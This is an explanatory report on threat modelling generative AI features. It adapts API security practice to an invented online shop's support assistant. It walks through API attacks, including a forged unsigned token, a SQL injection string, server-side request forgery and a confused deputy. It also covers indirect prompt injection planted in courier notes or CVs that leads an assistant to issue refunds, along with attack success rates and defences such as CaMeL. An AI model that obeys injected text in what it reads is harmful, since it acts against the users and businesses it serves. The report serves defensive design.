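# Threat modelling generative AI features before release: questions adapted from API security

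## What threat modelling is and what a generative AI feature consists of

Threat modelling means examining a system's design for ways someone could abuse it, then deciding what to change. Software teams do it with diagrams and lists, preferably before they write the code. Security teams apply it to many things, including application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of operations that one program offers to another. Each operation, such as "get order" or "issue refund", is called an endpoint.

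A generative AI feature is a product function that sends input to a generative model and shows or acts on the model's output. It usually receives input through an API and reaches other systems through other APIs, so much of the method used to threat model APIs still applies.

In *What is threat modeling?*, part of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a working group of fifteen practitioners reduced the method to four questions. One of them, "What are we working on?", calls for a description of the system, often just a sketch on a whiteboard. Adam Shostack, a member of the group who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, refined the questions between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains that a team that asks what it is "building" may feel obliged to analyse the whole product, including parts that are now hard to change, while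 asking what it is "working on" lets it keep to this month's feature.

The question "What can go wrong?" deliberately avoids the word "threat" so that people who don't know security jargon can answer it too. In answer to "What are we going to do about it?", a team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. Shostack describes a signup process that collects pictures of identity documents that nobody looks at again. Securing the pictures is a heavy burden, so the sensible answer is to stop collecting them.

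The last question is "Did we do a good enough job?" in the Manifesto and "Did we do a good job?" in Shostack's version. He accepts that "good enough" suits organisations that are just starting, but thinks it draws attention away from the long run and is hard to define. The Manifesto's wording is probably more useful for a team with a release date, since someone eventually has to decide whether the analysis is sufficient.

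### Diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Most teams answer "What are we working on?" with a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 magazine article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, draws one for Fabrikam, an invented company that wants to gather accounting files from its sales force and produce weekly reports. Circles stand for running programs, pairs of parallel lines for stored data, rectangles for people and systems outside, and arrows for data on the move. In the first version, the salespeople's laptops send files to the server, where a program analyses them and puts the results into a database. The diagram shows nobody reading the database, because the customer never mentioned readers. The article treats this as an error and redraws the diagram, since data that someone will read needs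 a reader in the drawing.

A trust boundary is a line in the diagram where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Fabrikam's trust boundary runs between the laptops and the server. The server's designers cannot assume that a file came from the company's own accounting program, because an attacker could send anything. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* says that calls across a trust boundary often need authentication (who is calling?) and authorisation (may they do this?), and that data crossing it may need validation.

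Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective element of the diagram. In their example, the flow from Fabrikam's analysis program to its database lies inside the boundary, so a strict theorist would skip it. But if the database is on another machine, that flow is likely to face much the same threats as the one from the laptops.

Many teams use STRIDE, a list of six threat types from Microsoft, to answer the question "What can go wrong?" Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) presented it to the company's product teams in *The threats to our products*, for use during the design phase. Their article appeared in an internal journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not publicly available for more than a decade.

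Kohnfelder and Garg separate three words that people often mix up. A threat is something that could happen and do harm, a vulnerability is the flaw that lets it happen, and an attack is what someone does to exploit the flaw. A team can list a design's threats before writing any code, when there are no coding errors to find yet. Hernan and colleagues pair each STRIDE type with the security property that guards against it, and Fabrikam provides an example of each.

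| Threat type | Meaning | Property that guards against it | Example at Fabrikam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Authentication | A fake collection program receives the files that salespeople meant for the real one |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | Someone alters sales figures on their way across the internet |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation | A salesperson overwrites old figures and denies having done so |
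| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not have it | Confidentiality | A competitor obtains the list of salespeople |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Availability | An attacker makes the server unreachable on the last day of the quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Authorisation | An attacker gets the collection program to run the attacker's code |

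The team then checks each element of the diagram in turn, a procedure that *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) calls "STRIDE per element". The team checks data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, processes for all six STRIDE threats, and external people and systems for only spoofing and repudiation. This is tedious, but the result depends less on what the team happens to remember.

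Threat modelling does not prove that a system is secure. Microsoft recommends STRIDE for novices in particular and warns that it may miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. Hernan and colleagues concede that nobody can yet show that components which each resist a threat on their own still resist it once joined, and that threats frequently appear only when systems are joined. This matters more for a generative AI feature than it did for a sales database, because the feature joins several systems whose makers may not have designed them to work together.

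### Why before release

Shostack compares threat modelling to measuring twice before cutting, or before pouring concrete. Software is sometimes easier to change than concrete, until other software depends on it. When a team changes an API, a file format or even the layout of its log messages, everything that relied on the old form has to change too.

An endpoint might return a customer's whole record to an app that needs only the delivery date. While the design is still on a whiteboard, the team can simply erase the extra fields. A year after release, a mobile app may display one of those fields and a partner company's software may need another, so removing them means finding every client, agreeing on a new format and waiting for people to update. Permissions also become harder to change after release. If a nightly job has come to rely on write access, removing it breaks the job.

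Finding a problem late also leaves a team with fewer choices and, in Shostack's experience, leads to arguments about whose problem has priority. Microsoft likewise calls security work at the design stage "much cheaper and less risky" than adding it afterwards. Neither gives figures for the saving, but most people who have tried to withdraw an old endpoint will recognise that late changes are harder to make. The Manifesto recommends analysing threats early and frequently, and keeping the analysis in step with the design as it changes.

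### One request through a generative AI feature

Following a single request is the easiest way to see the parts of a generative AI feature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes most of these parts in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

The request starts when a person types a message and perhaps attaches a file. Ordinary software written by the product team receives this user input and does much of the later processing. The model itself only takes in text (some models also take images or sound) and returns an output.

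The software places the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, before the user's message. In NIST's example, the developer tells the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. The developer writes these instructions once, and the software includes them every time it calls the model.

Many features then perform retrieval, which means fetching documents and adding them to the model's input so that it can answer from them. The documents may come from a database, a folder of files or the open web. The context window is all the text that the model reads in one call, from the system prompt to the last retrieved page. In NIST's illustration, a user asks about the net income of a company called ACME, receives an answer, and then asks, "What was their operating cash flow?" The word "their" makes sense only with the earlier exchange, so the context includes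 that exchange along with the system prompt, the new question and two documents on ACME's results.

The diagram should show the assembly of all this text as a separate step. Microsoft's February 2026 post *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats this step as a separate security boundary, on the grounds that unexamined assumptions about which text to trust build up there. It also advises teams to map any memory, meaning text that the feature keeps from one use and puts back into the context in another.

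The next step is the model call, in which the software sends the context window to the model and gets an output back. The model may run on an outside provider's machines, where the team reaches it through a hosted model API, or on an inference server, which is software that loads a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and answers requests.

Output handling is what the software does with the text the model returns. The software can show the text in a chat window, use it to fill part of a web page, or turn it into a command that runs without a person looking at it first.

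Some of the model's outputs are tool calls. A tool call names an operation and supplies the details, such as an order number. The surrounding software, not the model, then sends the request to another system, usually through an API. The software adds the result to the context window and calls the model again, and one message from a user can set off several such rounds. NIST calls a system that works in this loop an agent.

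The last component is the log. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends audit trails that cover prompts, tools and outputs, so that a team can trace what led to an action. A log of prompts contains whatever customers wrote, so it belongs in the diagram as a data store. The surrounding software is a process, and the user is an outside party. The model is a process if the team runs it and an outside party if a provider does.

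Prompt injection is an attack on generative AI features in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker enters the text as the user, and indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as a web page or a retrieved document.

In August, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) ranked prompt injection first in its list of risks for applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that it came first for the third year running, although relatively few incidents have been recorded. The ranking therefore seems to reflect practitioners' judgement of the danger more than the amount of damage done.

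### The support assistant and the four attack-context questions

From here on, this report uses an invented example. An online shop is designing a support assistant that customers will use through a chat window on its website. The assistant reads their messages and any attachments, such as an invoice or a photograph of a damaged parcel. It retrieves help articles about topics like delivery times and returns, looks up orders through the shop's internal API, and can issue small refunds.

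Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived cracked and attaches a picture. The software puts the system prompt, the message, the picture and the help article on breakages into the context window and calls the model. The model outputs a call to the "get order" tool. The software makes that request, adds the order details to the context and calls the model again, which then outputs a call to the "issue refund" tool. The software makes that request too, adds the result to the context and calls the model a third time. The model outputs a short apology with the amount of the refund, which the software shows to the customer, and the software logs the exchange.

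"What can go wrong?" applies to this assistant as much as to Fabrikam's database, but on its own the question gives a team new to language models little to start from. One way to narrow it is to use NIST's taxonomy, which sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls (the queries, the documents the model will read, the model itself or its training data) and partly by how much the attacker knows about the model. The team's own design decisions determine much of what an attacker can control and know.

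An attack-context question is a design-time question whose answer decides which attacks are possible: what the attacker can reach, know and cause. The term is a descriptive label and does not come from a standard. There are four such questions:

1. Which model does the feature use, and what can an attacker find out about that model or try on a copy of it?
2. How is the model served: through a hosted model API, or from an inference server that the team has to secure itself?
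3. Which interfaces can an attacker reach, either by sending requests or by leaving text where the model will read it?
4. With whose permissions does the feature act when it looks up a record or executes a tool call?

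## How security teams threat-model an API

Before anyone proposes an assistant for the online shop, the shop already has an API. Its website, its staff's order screen and its courier company use the API to look up orders and request refunds. Two public documents cover most of what can go wrong with an API like this.

The first is the OWASP API Security Top 10, a list of common kinds of weakness. OWASP runs a separate project for APIs because many of them never go through rigorous security testing. It published the first list on 31 December 2019 and the second in June 2023, according to *OWASP API Security Top 10 project*, and the 2023 edition is still current. The list is easy to confuse with later OWASP lists. The 2025 list covered in *Issue 284* of an API security newsletter is for web applications in general, and the 2026 list from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) is for language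 models. OWASP calls the API list an "awareness document" in release notes that appear in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, so a team that has checked all ten items has not necessarily finished its threat model.

The second document, *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), is longer and more prescriptive. It describes the risks and then recommends controls. NIST published it as Special Publication 800-228, and a March 2026 update added a list of 32 risks in seven categories: visibility, authorisation, authentication, resource consumption, information leakage, input validation and credential management.

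Nearly everything in the two documents answers one of six questions. Neither document is a step-by-step procedure, but a team can ask these questions about a design in order.

### Which endpoints exist?

Threat modelling starts with a list of endpoints, because a team can't protect one it has forgotten. Chandramouli and Butcher think that most organisations have gaps in their lists, even those that otherwise keep good inventories. Separate teams build APIs, mergers bring in more, and nobody combines the records. A developer may set up an endpoint for debugging and skip the security review, which creates a "shadow" API. A team may also replace an API but leave the old one running as a "zombie" because a few callers haven't moved yet.

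Suppose the shop's website reads order 1042 by sending the request `GET /v2/orders/1042`. The team added a check to version 2 that the order belongs to the customer asking for it, but version 1, which lacks this check, still runs because an old mobile app needs it. An attacker can therefore read another customer's order by sending `GET /v1/orders/1042`. Reviewing only version 2 would not reveal this problem, which OWASP calls improper inventory management.

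Each entry in the inventory needs a specification of what the endpoint accepts and returns, and a named owner, so people know whom to call when something breaks. Chandramouli and Butcher accept a set of wiki pages as a start, but they want teams to move to a machine-readable format eventually. If an API is already running, they also recommend comparing the inventory with live traffic to find zombie endpoints.

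### Who can call each one, and from where?

Chandramouli and Butcher sort APIs by who calls them. A first-party API serves other software inside the organisation, a second-party API serves partners such as the courier, and a third-party API serves customers. The last term is confusing because most people use "third party" to mean an outside supplier, but here it means the API that the shop itself provides to customers. An appendix to the same document uses plainer names for roughly the same classes: private, partner and public.

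External requests usually arrive through an API gateway, a server that matches each request to an endpoint and applies rules to it. Internal callers often bypass the gateway, so a team that puts all its checks in the gateway leaves its private endpoints unprotected.

Suppose a shop's developers expected only the staff's order screen to call the refund endpoint, so they never made the endpoint check who was calling. Someone breaks into the computer that prints parcel labels on the same network and sends `POST /internal/refunds` with an order number and an amount. (POST asks a server to create or do something.) The endpoint accepts any request from inside the network, so the refund goes through.

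Zero trust is the principle that a caller's network location gives it no permissions. Chandramouli and Butcher say there is "no meaningful distinction" between internal and external callers, because each running copy of a service now has its own perimeter. On every call, they want the traffic encrypted, the calling software authenticated and authorised, and the end user authenticated and authorised for the particular resource.

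A caller's location still affects how likely an attack is, because an attacker has to make some effort to get into the network before calling a private endpoint. "No meaningful distinction" is therefore probably too strong for threat modelling, although the API shouldn't use the caller's location to decide whether the refund goes through.

### How do callers prove who they are?

Logging in can feel as if it settles both authentication and authorisation, but it only establishes who is calling.

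After login, a caller usually proves its identity by attaching a piece of text called a token to each request. Many tokens are signed statements such as "customer 88, valid until noon", and the signature lets the server detect a forgery. One common format, the JSON Web Token, includes a field that names the signing algorithm, and "none" is a possible value. An attacker can therefore write a token for customer 88, set the algorithm to "none", leave the signature blank and send `GET /account`. A server that accepts this value skips the signature check and returns customer 88's account.

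Chandramouli and Butcher rule out such tokens, along with weak algorithms and long expiry times, and they want the server to check the signature and the expiry date every time. Many authentication failures are duller than the forged token. An application receives tokens and never looks at them, or a manufacturer ships every device with the same password, or a login page lets a program guess passwords all night. (Chandramouli and Butcher call this last one "credential stuffing". The term more often means trying passwords stolen from other sites.)

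They also point out that every request involves at least two identities: the software that sends it and the person or system the software is acting for. An API key might identify the shop's mobile app, while a token identifies the customer using it.

### What may each caller do to each record and function?

Three of the first five risks on OWASP's list concern authorisation. The top one is broken object-level authorisation, where the API doesn't check whether the caller may access a particular record. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives the example of a platform that hosts many shops, where an owner can read the accounts at `/api/shop1/financial_info`. The owner changes `shop1` to `shop2` and receives a competitor's accounts. Palo Alto Networks explains that in such cases the software has often checked whether the caller may use the endpoint, but not whether they may access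 the record. The invented shop has the same flaw if a customer who owns order 1042 can also retrieve someone else's order 1043. Consecutive order numbers increase the risk because a short script can request every order.

Function-level authorisation checks whether the caller may use an operation. In an example from *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization*, ordinary users read their own details at `/api/users/v1/user/myinfo`. One of them guesses that administrators have a similar endpoint, tries `/api/admins/v1/users/all` and gets a list of every user. The app hides administrator functions from that user, but anyone can send a request without the app. The usual remedy is to refuse everyone by default and grant each operation to the groups that need it.

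Netrun Security's *OWASP API* distinguishes the two failures by whether the caller should have had access to the endpoint. If so, and the caller got someone else's record by changing an identifier, the object-level check failed; if not, the function-level check failed.

The difference affects where a team puts the fix. A gateway can do the function-level check, since it needs only the caller's role and the name of the endpoint. The object-level check has to be done where the system can look up who owns order 1043. Netrun Security warns that comparing the logged-in user's ID with the ID in the request covers only a small share of cases. An order number can't be meaningfully compared with a user ID, and staff may have good reason to open someone else's order.

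A caller may also be allowed to access a record but not every field in it. Suppose a customer updates a phone number with `PATCH /customers/88` (PATCH changes part of a record) and adds the field `"store_credit": 500` to the request. If the server copies every field it receives into the database, the customer now has $500 in store credit. A server can also reply with an internal field, such as debugging information, that the caller shouldn't see. OWASP listed these as separate risks until 2023, when it merged them because both come from a missing check on individual fields.

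An API can leak information even when it refuses a request. If the shop's API answers "not found" for an order that doesn't exist and "permission denied" for one that belongs to someone else, an attacker can work out which order numbers are in use, and from those roughly how much the shop sells. Chandramouli and Butcher therefore want servers to authenticate first, then authorise, and only then check the details of the request. If a server checks the details first, a stranger who tries to create a discount code called SUMMER might learn that the name is taken, even though they aren't allowed to create codes.

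### How much can one call consume?

An employee authorized to search orders could send `GET /orders?from=1972-01-01&limit=1000000` and keep the database busy for minutes. The request passes all identity and permission checks, so only a limit on the date range or number of results will stop it. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest basing such limits on normal use. If a typical user has 100 items, a page of results might hold at most 1,000. A system for viewing recent events might go back only 30 days.

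Some requests take an attacker almost no effort but use a lot of the victim's resources. A zip bomb, for example, is a small compressed file that expands to an enormous size when a server opens it. Other calls spend money or bother people outside the system. If `POST /login/send-code` sends a text message, an attacker can call it repeatedly to run up the shop's phone bill and pester a customer. Scalpers can also do harm by using a script to buy up stock, even if each purchase would be fine on its own. OWASP lists this problem separately as unrestricted access to sensitive business flows, and Chandramouli and Butcher note that fixing it sometimes involves changing how the business works.

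The usual defence is a rate limit, which caps the number of calls in a period. But if all users share a limit of 1,000 requests every five minutes, one attacker can use up all 1,000 and shut everyone else out. Chandramouli and Butcher therefore recommend separate limits for each user.

They also recommend setting rate limits over short periods. A limit of 24,000 requests a day allows the same average rate as 1,000 an hour, or about 83 every five minutes. But under the daily limit, a client can send all 24,000 in the first hour, straining the server, and then have every request refused for the other 23. With the five-minute limit, the server processes at most 83 requests from that client per period, and a client that exceeds the limit can send requests again within minutes.

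These limits should apply to internal callers too. According to Chandramouli and Butcher, a developer in most organisations is much more likely to take down an internal service by accident than an outsider is to do it on purpose. They offer no figures, but the claim is plausible, since a loop left running by mistake can overload a database.

### Which other systems does it call in turn?

Suppose the shop's returns form lets customers give the web address of a photograph instead of uploading one. An attacker sends a `POST /returns` request and puts the address of the shop's payroll server in the photograph field. Nobody can reach that server from outside the network, but the shop's software fetches the address from inside and may show the attacker the response. OWASP calls this server-side request forgery. An inventory of incoming endpoints wouldn't reveal this risk, because the payroll server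 has no public endpoint.

An attacker can also reach an API through the systems it calls. StackHawk's *Understanding and Protecting Against OWASP API10* describes an application that requests the weather in London on a given date from another company's API. An attacker who has taken over that API makes it reply with a redirect to an address the attacker controls. If the application follows redirects without checking them, it repeats its request at that address and sends its data to the attacker.

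Developers often trust data from other companies' APIs more than what users type, so attackers target those APIs, according to Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* The shop should examine the courier's replies as closely as a customer's input. Checking only the format isn't enough. Chandramouli and Butcher give the example of a name field that must be text of under 100 characters. A database command can satisfy that rule and still do damage if the software later runs it.

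### Whose identity travels with the request?

When a request passes through several services, the question of who is making it comes up again at each one. By the time the request reaches the order database, the immediate caller is usually another program. Chandramouli and Butcher want every service along the way to identify both the calling software and the end user, and they go through the ways either identity can be lost.

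A nightly job that looks for late parcels has a software identity but no user, because nobody is logged in when it runs. The team can give the job a user identity through a service account, with permissions they can set and audit like any other user's. Letting the order service accept requests without a user from that one job is easier, but such exceptions tend to go wrong, and someone else may find a way to use them.

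If a cloud provider's gateway checks a customer's login but forwards the request without recording which program sent it, an online shop can identify the customer but can't tell its own mobile app from a script. If the gateway can pass on a token for the calling program, the first service behind it has to handle the identities of the gateway, the program and the customer.

Older systems may send both identities in forms that newer ones don't support. An application might have to handle certificates, API keys and several kinds of token, and developers facing that many combinations may leave all the checking to the gateway. Chandramouli and Butcher propose that the gateway translate every incoming credential into one standard form for users and one for software, using a "token server" that maps identities to each other. They call this canonicalisation. A second gateway can do the reverse for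 outgoing calls, for instance by swapping an internal identity for the one that the courier's API requires.

A gateway that translates credentials can become a confused deputy, a program with wide permissions that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. If the gateway holds many callers' credentials, one caller may get it to use another's.

The shop could have a confused deputy even without a gateway. Its invoice service is allowed to read every order because it has to produce invoices for all of them. A customer sends `POST /invoices` with order number 1043, which belongs to a stranger. The invoice service requests that order from the order service using its own credential. The order service accepts the credential and returns the record, and the customer receives an invoice with the stranger's name and address. Both services acted within their permissions, but neither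 checked whether the customer was allowed to see order 1043.

Chandramouli and Butcher suggest checking more strictly before a program may use a credential, and splitting the deputy into parts that each hold only one. Splitting helps when a program might pick the wrong credential, but it wouldn't have helped here, because the invoice service had only one credential, and it was the right one. The shop needs their other rule, that each request should carry both the customer's identity and the service's, so that the order service can check both. The same problem is harder to solve when a language model chooses which requests to make.

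### What to decide before release and what to check on every call

Chandramouli and Butcher divide their controls into pre-runtime protections, which a team applies while it designs, builds and tests an API, and runtime protections, which apply to each request and response once the API is live. They split each group into basic controls, which every organisation should adopt at once, and advanced controls, which it should adopt depending on the risk. The basic controls mostly check information outside the request's contents, such as its headers. Many advanced controls read the contents, which takes processing time and slows the reply.

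Here are some of their main controls, sorted by question:

| Question | Before release | On live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Which endpoints exist? | Write a specification, name an owner, add the endpoint to the inventory | Compare live traffic with the inventory |
| Who can call each one? | Classify the API as public, partner or private | Encrypt every call and authorise the calling software, inside the network too |
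| How do callers prove who they are? | Choose standard login and token schemes | Verify the token's signature and expiry date |
| What may each caller do? | Mark the permission that each endpoint and field requires | Check the user's right to the record and remove fields the user may not see |
| How much can one call consume? | Set maximum sizes, ranges of values and rate limits | Enforce the limits and cut off slow requests |
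| Which other systems does it call? | Decide how much the API may use outside services | Exchange credentials on the way out and raise an alert on sudden spikes |

Most items in the last column depend on the middle column. A gateway can strip internal fields from every reply to an outsider only if someone has marked them as internal. Otherwise, each team has to write that rule into its own code, which Chandramouli and Butcher consider much harder to get right and to audit. OWASP's remaining entry, security misconfiguration, fits the table less well because it largely concerns how people set up the finished system, such as whether error messages reveal software versions. A design review will catch only part of it.

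A team can answer all six questions about "issue refund" without knowing the name of any attack. For example, only the staff's order screen might be able to reach the endpoint, and it must present its own credential as well as the staff member's token. Staff may refund orders from their own region, up to 50 dollars each and 20 times an hour, and the endpoint calls the payment company. The team now knows the endpoint's reach, who is calling it, what authority they have, and that the company could lose at most 1,000 dollars an hour for each member of staff. When the team then goes through STRIDE, "elevation of privilege" means something specific that it can test, such as a refund of 51 dollars or one for an order from another region.

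## What changes when a language model sits behind the interface

Until now, only the staff's order screen could call the shop's "issue refund" endpoint, and a staff member decided on each refund. Once the support assistant can call it too, the decision depends on a language model's output, which depends on text that customers and other outsiders have written.

Security practitioners began adapting their methods to features like this in 2023. GTKlondike published *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* through AI Village, a community of security researchers, in the same week that OWASP started its list for language models. Its threat model uses an ordinary data-flow diagram and applies STRIDE at each of three trust boundaries around the model. The main change from older practice is that it also treats the model's output as untrusted, because anyone who can influence the input may be able to influence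 the output.

That July, Rami McCarthy wrote *How to securely build product features using AI APIs* for tl;dr sec. The guide is for teams that build on another company's model and can leave most of the risks of training it to that company. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* follows up a talk at the company's 2023 conference and applies Shostack's four questions to such features.

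### The API questions, adapted

The table below restates the six API questions for a generative AI feature. A seventh row covers the format of requests, which an API's specification normally settles. (A model's tokens are the words and parts of words it processes. They have nothing to do with login tokens.)

| API question | Generative AI version | Does the old control still work? |
|---|---|---|
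| Which endpoints exist? | Which models, prompts, document sources, memories and tools does the feature use? | Yes, with a longer inventory |
| Who can call each one, and from where? | Who can put text where the model will read it? | Partly: a gateway stops unauthorised callers, but not the authors of documents |
| How do callers prove who they are? | Who wrote each piece of text in the context window? | Partly: a login identifies the user, but not the author of the user's attachment |
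| What may each caller do to each record and function? | What may the feature do for this user, whatever the model outputs? | Yes, if the system that holds the records does the check |
| How much can one call consume? | How many tokens, model calls and tool calls can one message set off? | Yes, if the limits count tokens and money as well as requests |
| Which other systems does it call in turn? | Which tool calls can the model's output trigger, and with what details? | Partly: a list of permitted tools helps, but an attacker can misuse a permitted tool |
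| What does a valid request look like? | What can free text ask for? | Not for the message itself, but a strict format still works for tool calls |

Rate limits need the most obvious change. A limit of 20 messages an hour counts "Where is my parcel?" and a 50-page attachment that sets off five rounds of tool calls as one message each, even though the software may send all 50 pages to the model again in each round. Providers usually charge by the token, so an attacker can run up the shop's bill without taking anything offline. The tl;dr sec guide calls this economic denial of service. It recommends caching answers for reuse to save money, but warns that a badly built cache can show one customer's data to another. ChatGPT had a bug of this kind in 2023.

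Authorisation works as before if it stays outside the model. An instruction in the shop's system prompt, such as "only refund orders that belong to this customer", would be just more text for the model to read. GTKlondike points out that language models don't enforce authorisation themselves, and recommends treating a model's access to data like a typical user's, with the checks at the data source.

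The shop's specification might require a chat message to be text of under 2,000 characters. Both "Where is my parcel?" and "Refund every order I have ever placed" meet that rule. A caller who sends `GET /v2/orders/1042` can only name an order, but a customer in a chat can ask for anything. Format checks become useful again when the model outputs a tool call, because software can verify that the order number is a number and the amount is at most 50 dollars.

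How many attacks get through depends heavily on how carefully the application checks the model's tool calls. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) collected 33 working variants of attacks on tool calls, some of which added an extra email recipient or a disguised web address. Checking only the tool's name would have let 27 through, simple checks on the call's details 18, and stricter ones 6. A check that tied each call to the user's own request would have let through only 1.

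### Instructions and data share one channel

SQL injection is the attack that security teams most often compare with prompt injection. SQL is the language in which software queries many databases. Suppose the shop's software builds a query by pasting in whatever order number the customer types:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '1042'`

An attacker types `1042' OR '1'='1` instead of just an order number. The first quotation mark closes the order number early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the query returns every order in the shop.

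Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The software first sends `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?`, which fixes the structure of the command, and then supplies the customer's input separately, so no input can change that structure. If an attacker enters `1042' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for an order with exactly that text as its number and finds none.

A language model has no equivalent of the question mark that holds a place for data in a parameterised SQL query. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and the system prompt and a customer's attachment both reach it as tokens. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling the attachment or training the model to prioritise the system prompt. But the labels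 are also text, and training only changes how likely the model is to follow an instruction. David C concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely, as they can with SQL injection. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the agency had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future".

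*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) places prompt injection in a longer line of attacks that pass data off as instructions. Engineers contained the earlier attacks by changing how systems were built, for instance by marking parts of a computer's memory as data that it must never run. A structural fix was possible for SQL injection because SQL's grammar lets the database tell where a command ends. English has no rule that marks where an instruction ends, and filters don't solve the problem because an attacker can always rephrase a sentence that a filter blocks.

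David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a confused deputy that nobody can fully fix. A team should assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools allow, and if the business can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection's history, in which attacks peaked around 2010 and safer defaults took a decade of breaches to spread. Injection no longer has its own entry in OWASP's API list, according to Invicti's *What's missing from the OWASP API Security Top 10 2023*, so the list is little help as a reminder.

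### The same input can give different outputs

If an API endpoint limits refunds to 50 dollars, one test with a 51-dollar refund shows whether the limit works, and repeating the test will give the same result. One test of an assistant shows much less, because a language model usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. If an attack succeeds 3% of the time, about one in 20 series of 100 tests will miss it.

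Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's output by lowering a setting called temperature, but this may not remove it completely. Narisetty and colleagues set the temperature to zero and ran the same attacks on an undefended agent three times. The average success rate was 25.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points between runs. Even if a model always gave the same response to the same prompt, an attacker could still try new wordings.

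Attackers succeed much more often when they can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, no longer its newest model, on coding tasks. Indirect prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%, so some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others. But 63% is still far too high a failure rate for a control meant to protect money.

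### Authors become callers

A driver for the shop's courier types "left with neighbour" into the courier's app, and the note becomes part of the order record. When customer 88 later asks the assistant about the parcel, "get order" returns the note and the model reads it. The driver, or someone who has broken into the courier's system, could instead write an instruction for the model in the note.

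If the model follows the instruction, the tool call goes out with customer 88's login. Authentication passes because customer 88 did log in, and the log may show customer 88 as the person who asked for the refund. The driver never called the shop's API and doesn't appear on its list of callers. In David C's example, a job applicant knows that a recruiter's model will read their CV and hides an instruction in it to approve the application.

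David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The assistant could then read the courier's note and report where the parcel is, but it couldn't issue a refund afterwards. A customer whose parcel is lost needs it to read the note and issue the refund. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks like this, where untrusted text has to lead to a real action, as the deepest open problem in the field.

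### Putting the defence outside the model

Nobody can make the model itself reliable, so researchers have tried to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the system around it. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts facts from it. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

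If a customer asks where order 1042 is, the program might get the order, have the second model find the delivery location, and show the answer. An instruction in the courier's note can't add a refund, because the program was complete before any model read the note. The note can still make the assistant report the wrong location. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the same point, that separating the models protects the choice of actions but not necessarily the data that goes into them. This is why CaMeL also labels the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the guarantee, in which changes to data labelled "untrusted" cannot influence any value that tests as trusted.

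CaMeL is the closest thing yet to a parameterised query, since it fixes the structure before the untrusted text arrives. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for agents with tools, it completed 77% of tasks and used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended system, which completed 84%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

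In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) doubt that a fixed plan can work in general. They describe an agent that has to fetch sales figures from an endpoint that no longer exists. A useful agent would read the new documentation and change its plan, but one with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark require such a change, so the benchmark probably makes fixed plans look more practical than they are.

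A more basic problem for the shop is that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and a customer seeking an undeserved refund is a possible attacker. The design would protect customers from the courier's note, but the shop would still need the refund service to check each claim.

Experimental results are encouraging for tools with a fixed format, though most come from weak models. Aljumaily and colleagues ran two small open models through 156 attack episodes for each defence. The models proposed the attacker's tool call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but a check that allowed only what the user's request required let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. A warning in the prompt barely helped the smaller model. Marking untrusted text and running a detector together cut the attacks to 12% on the smaller model and 0% on the larger, where they did better than the tool-call check.

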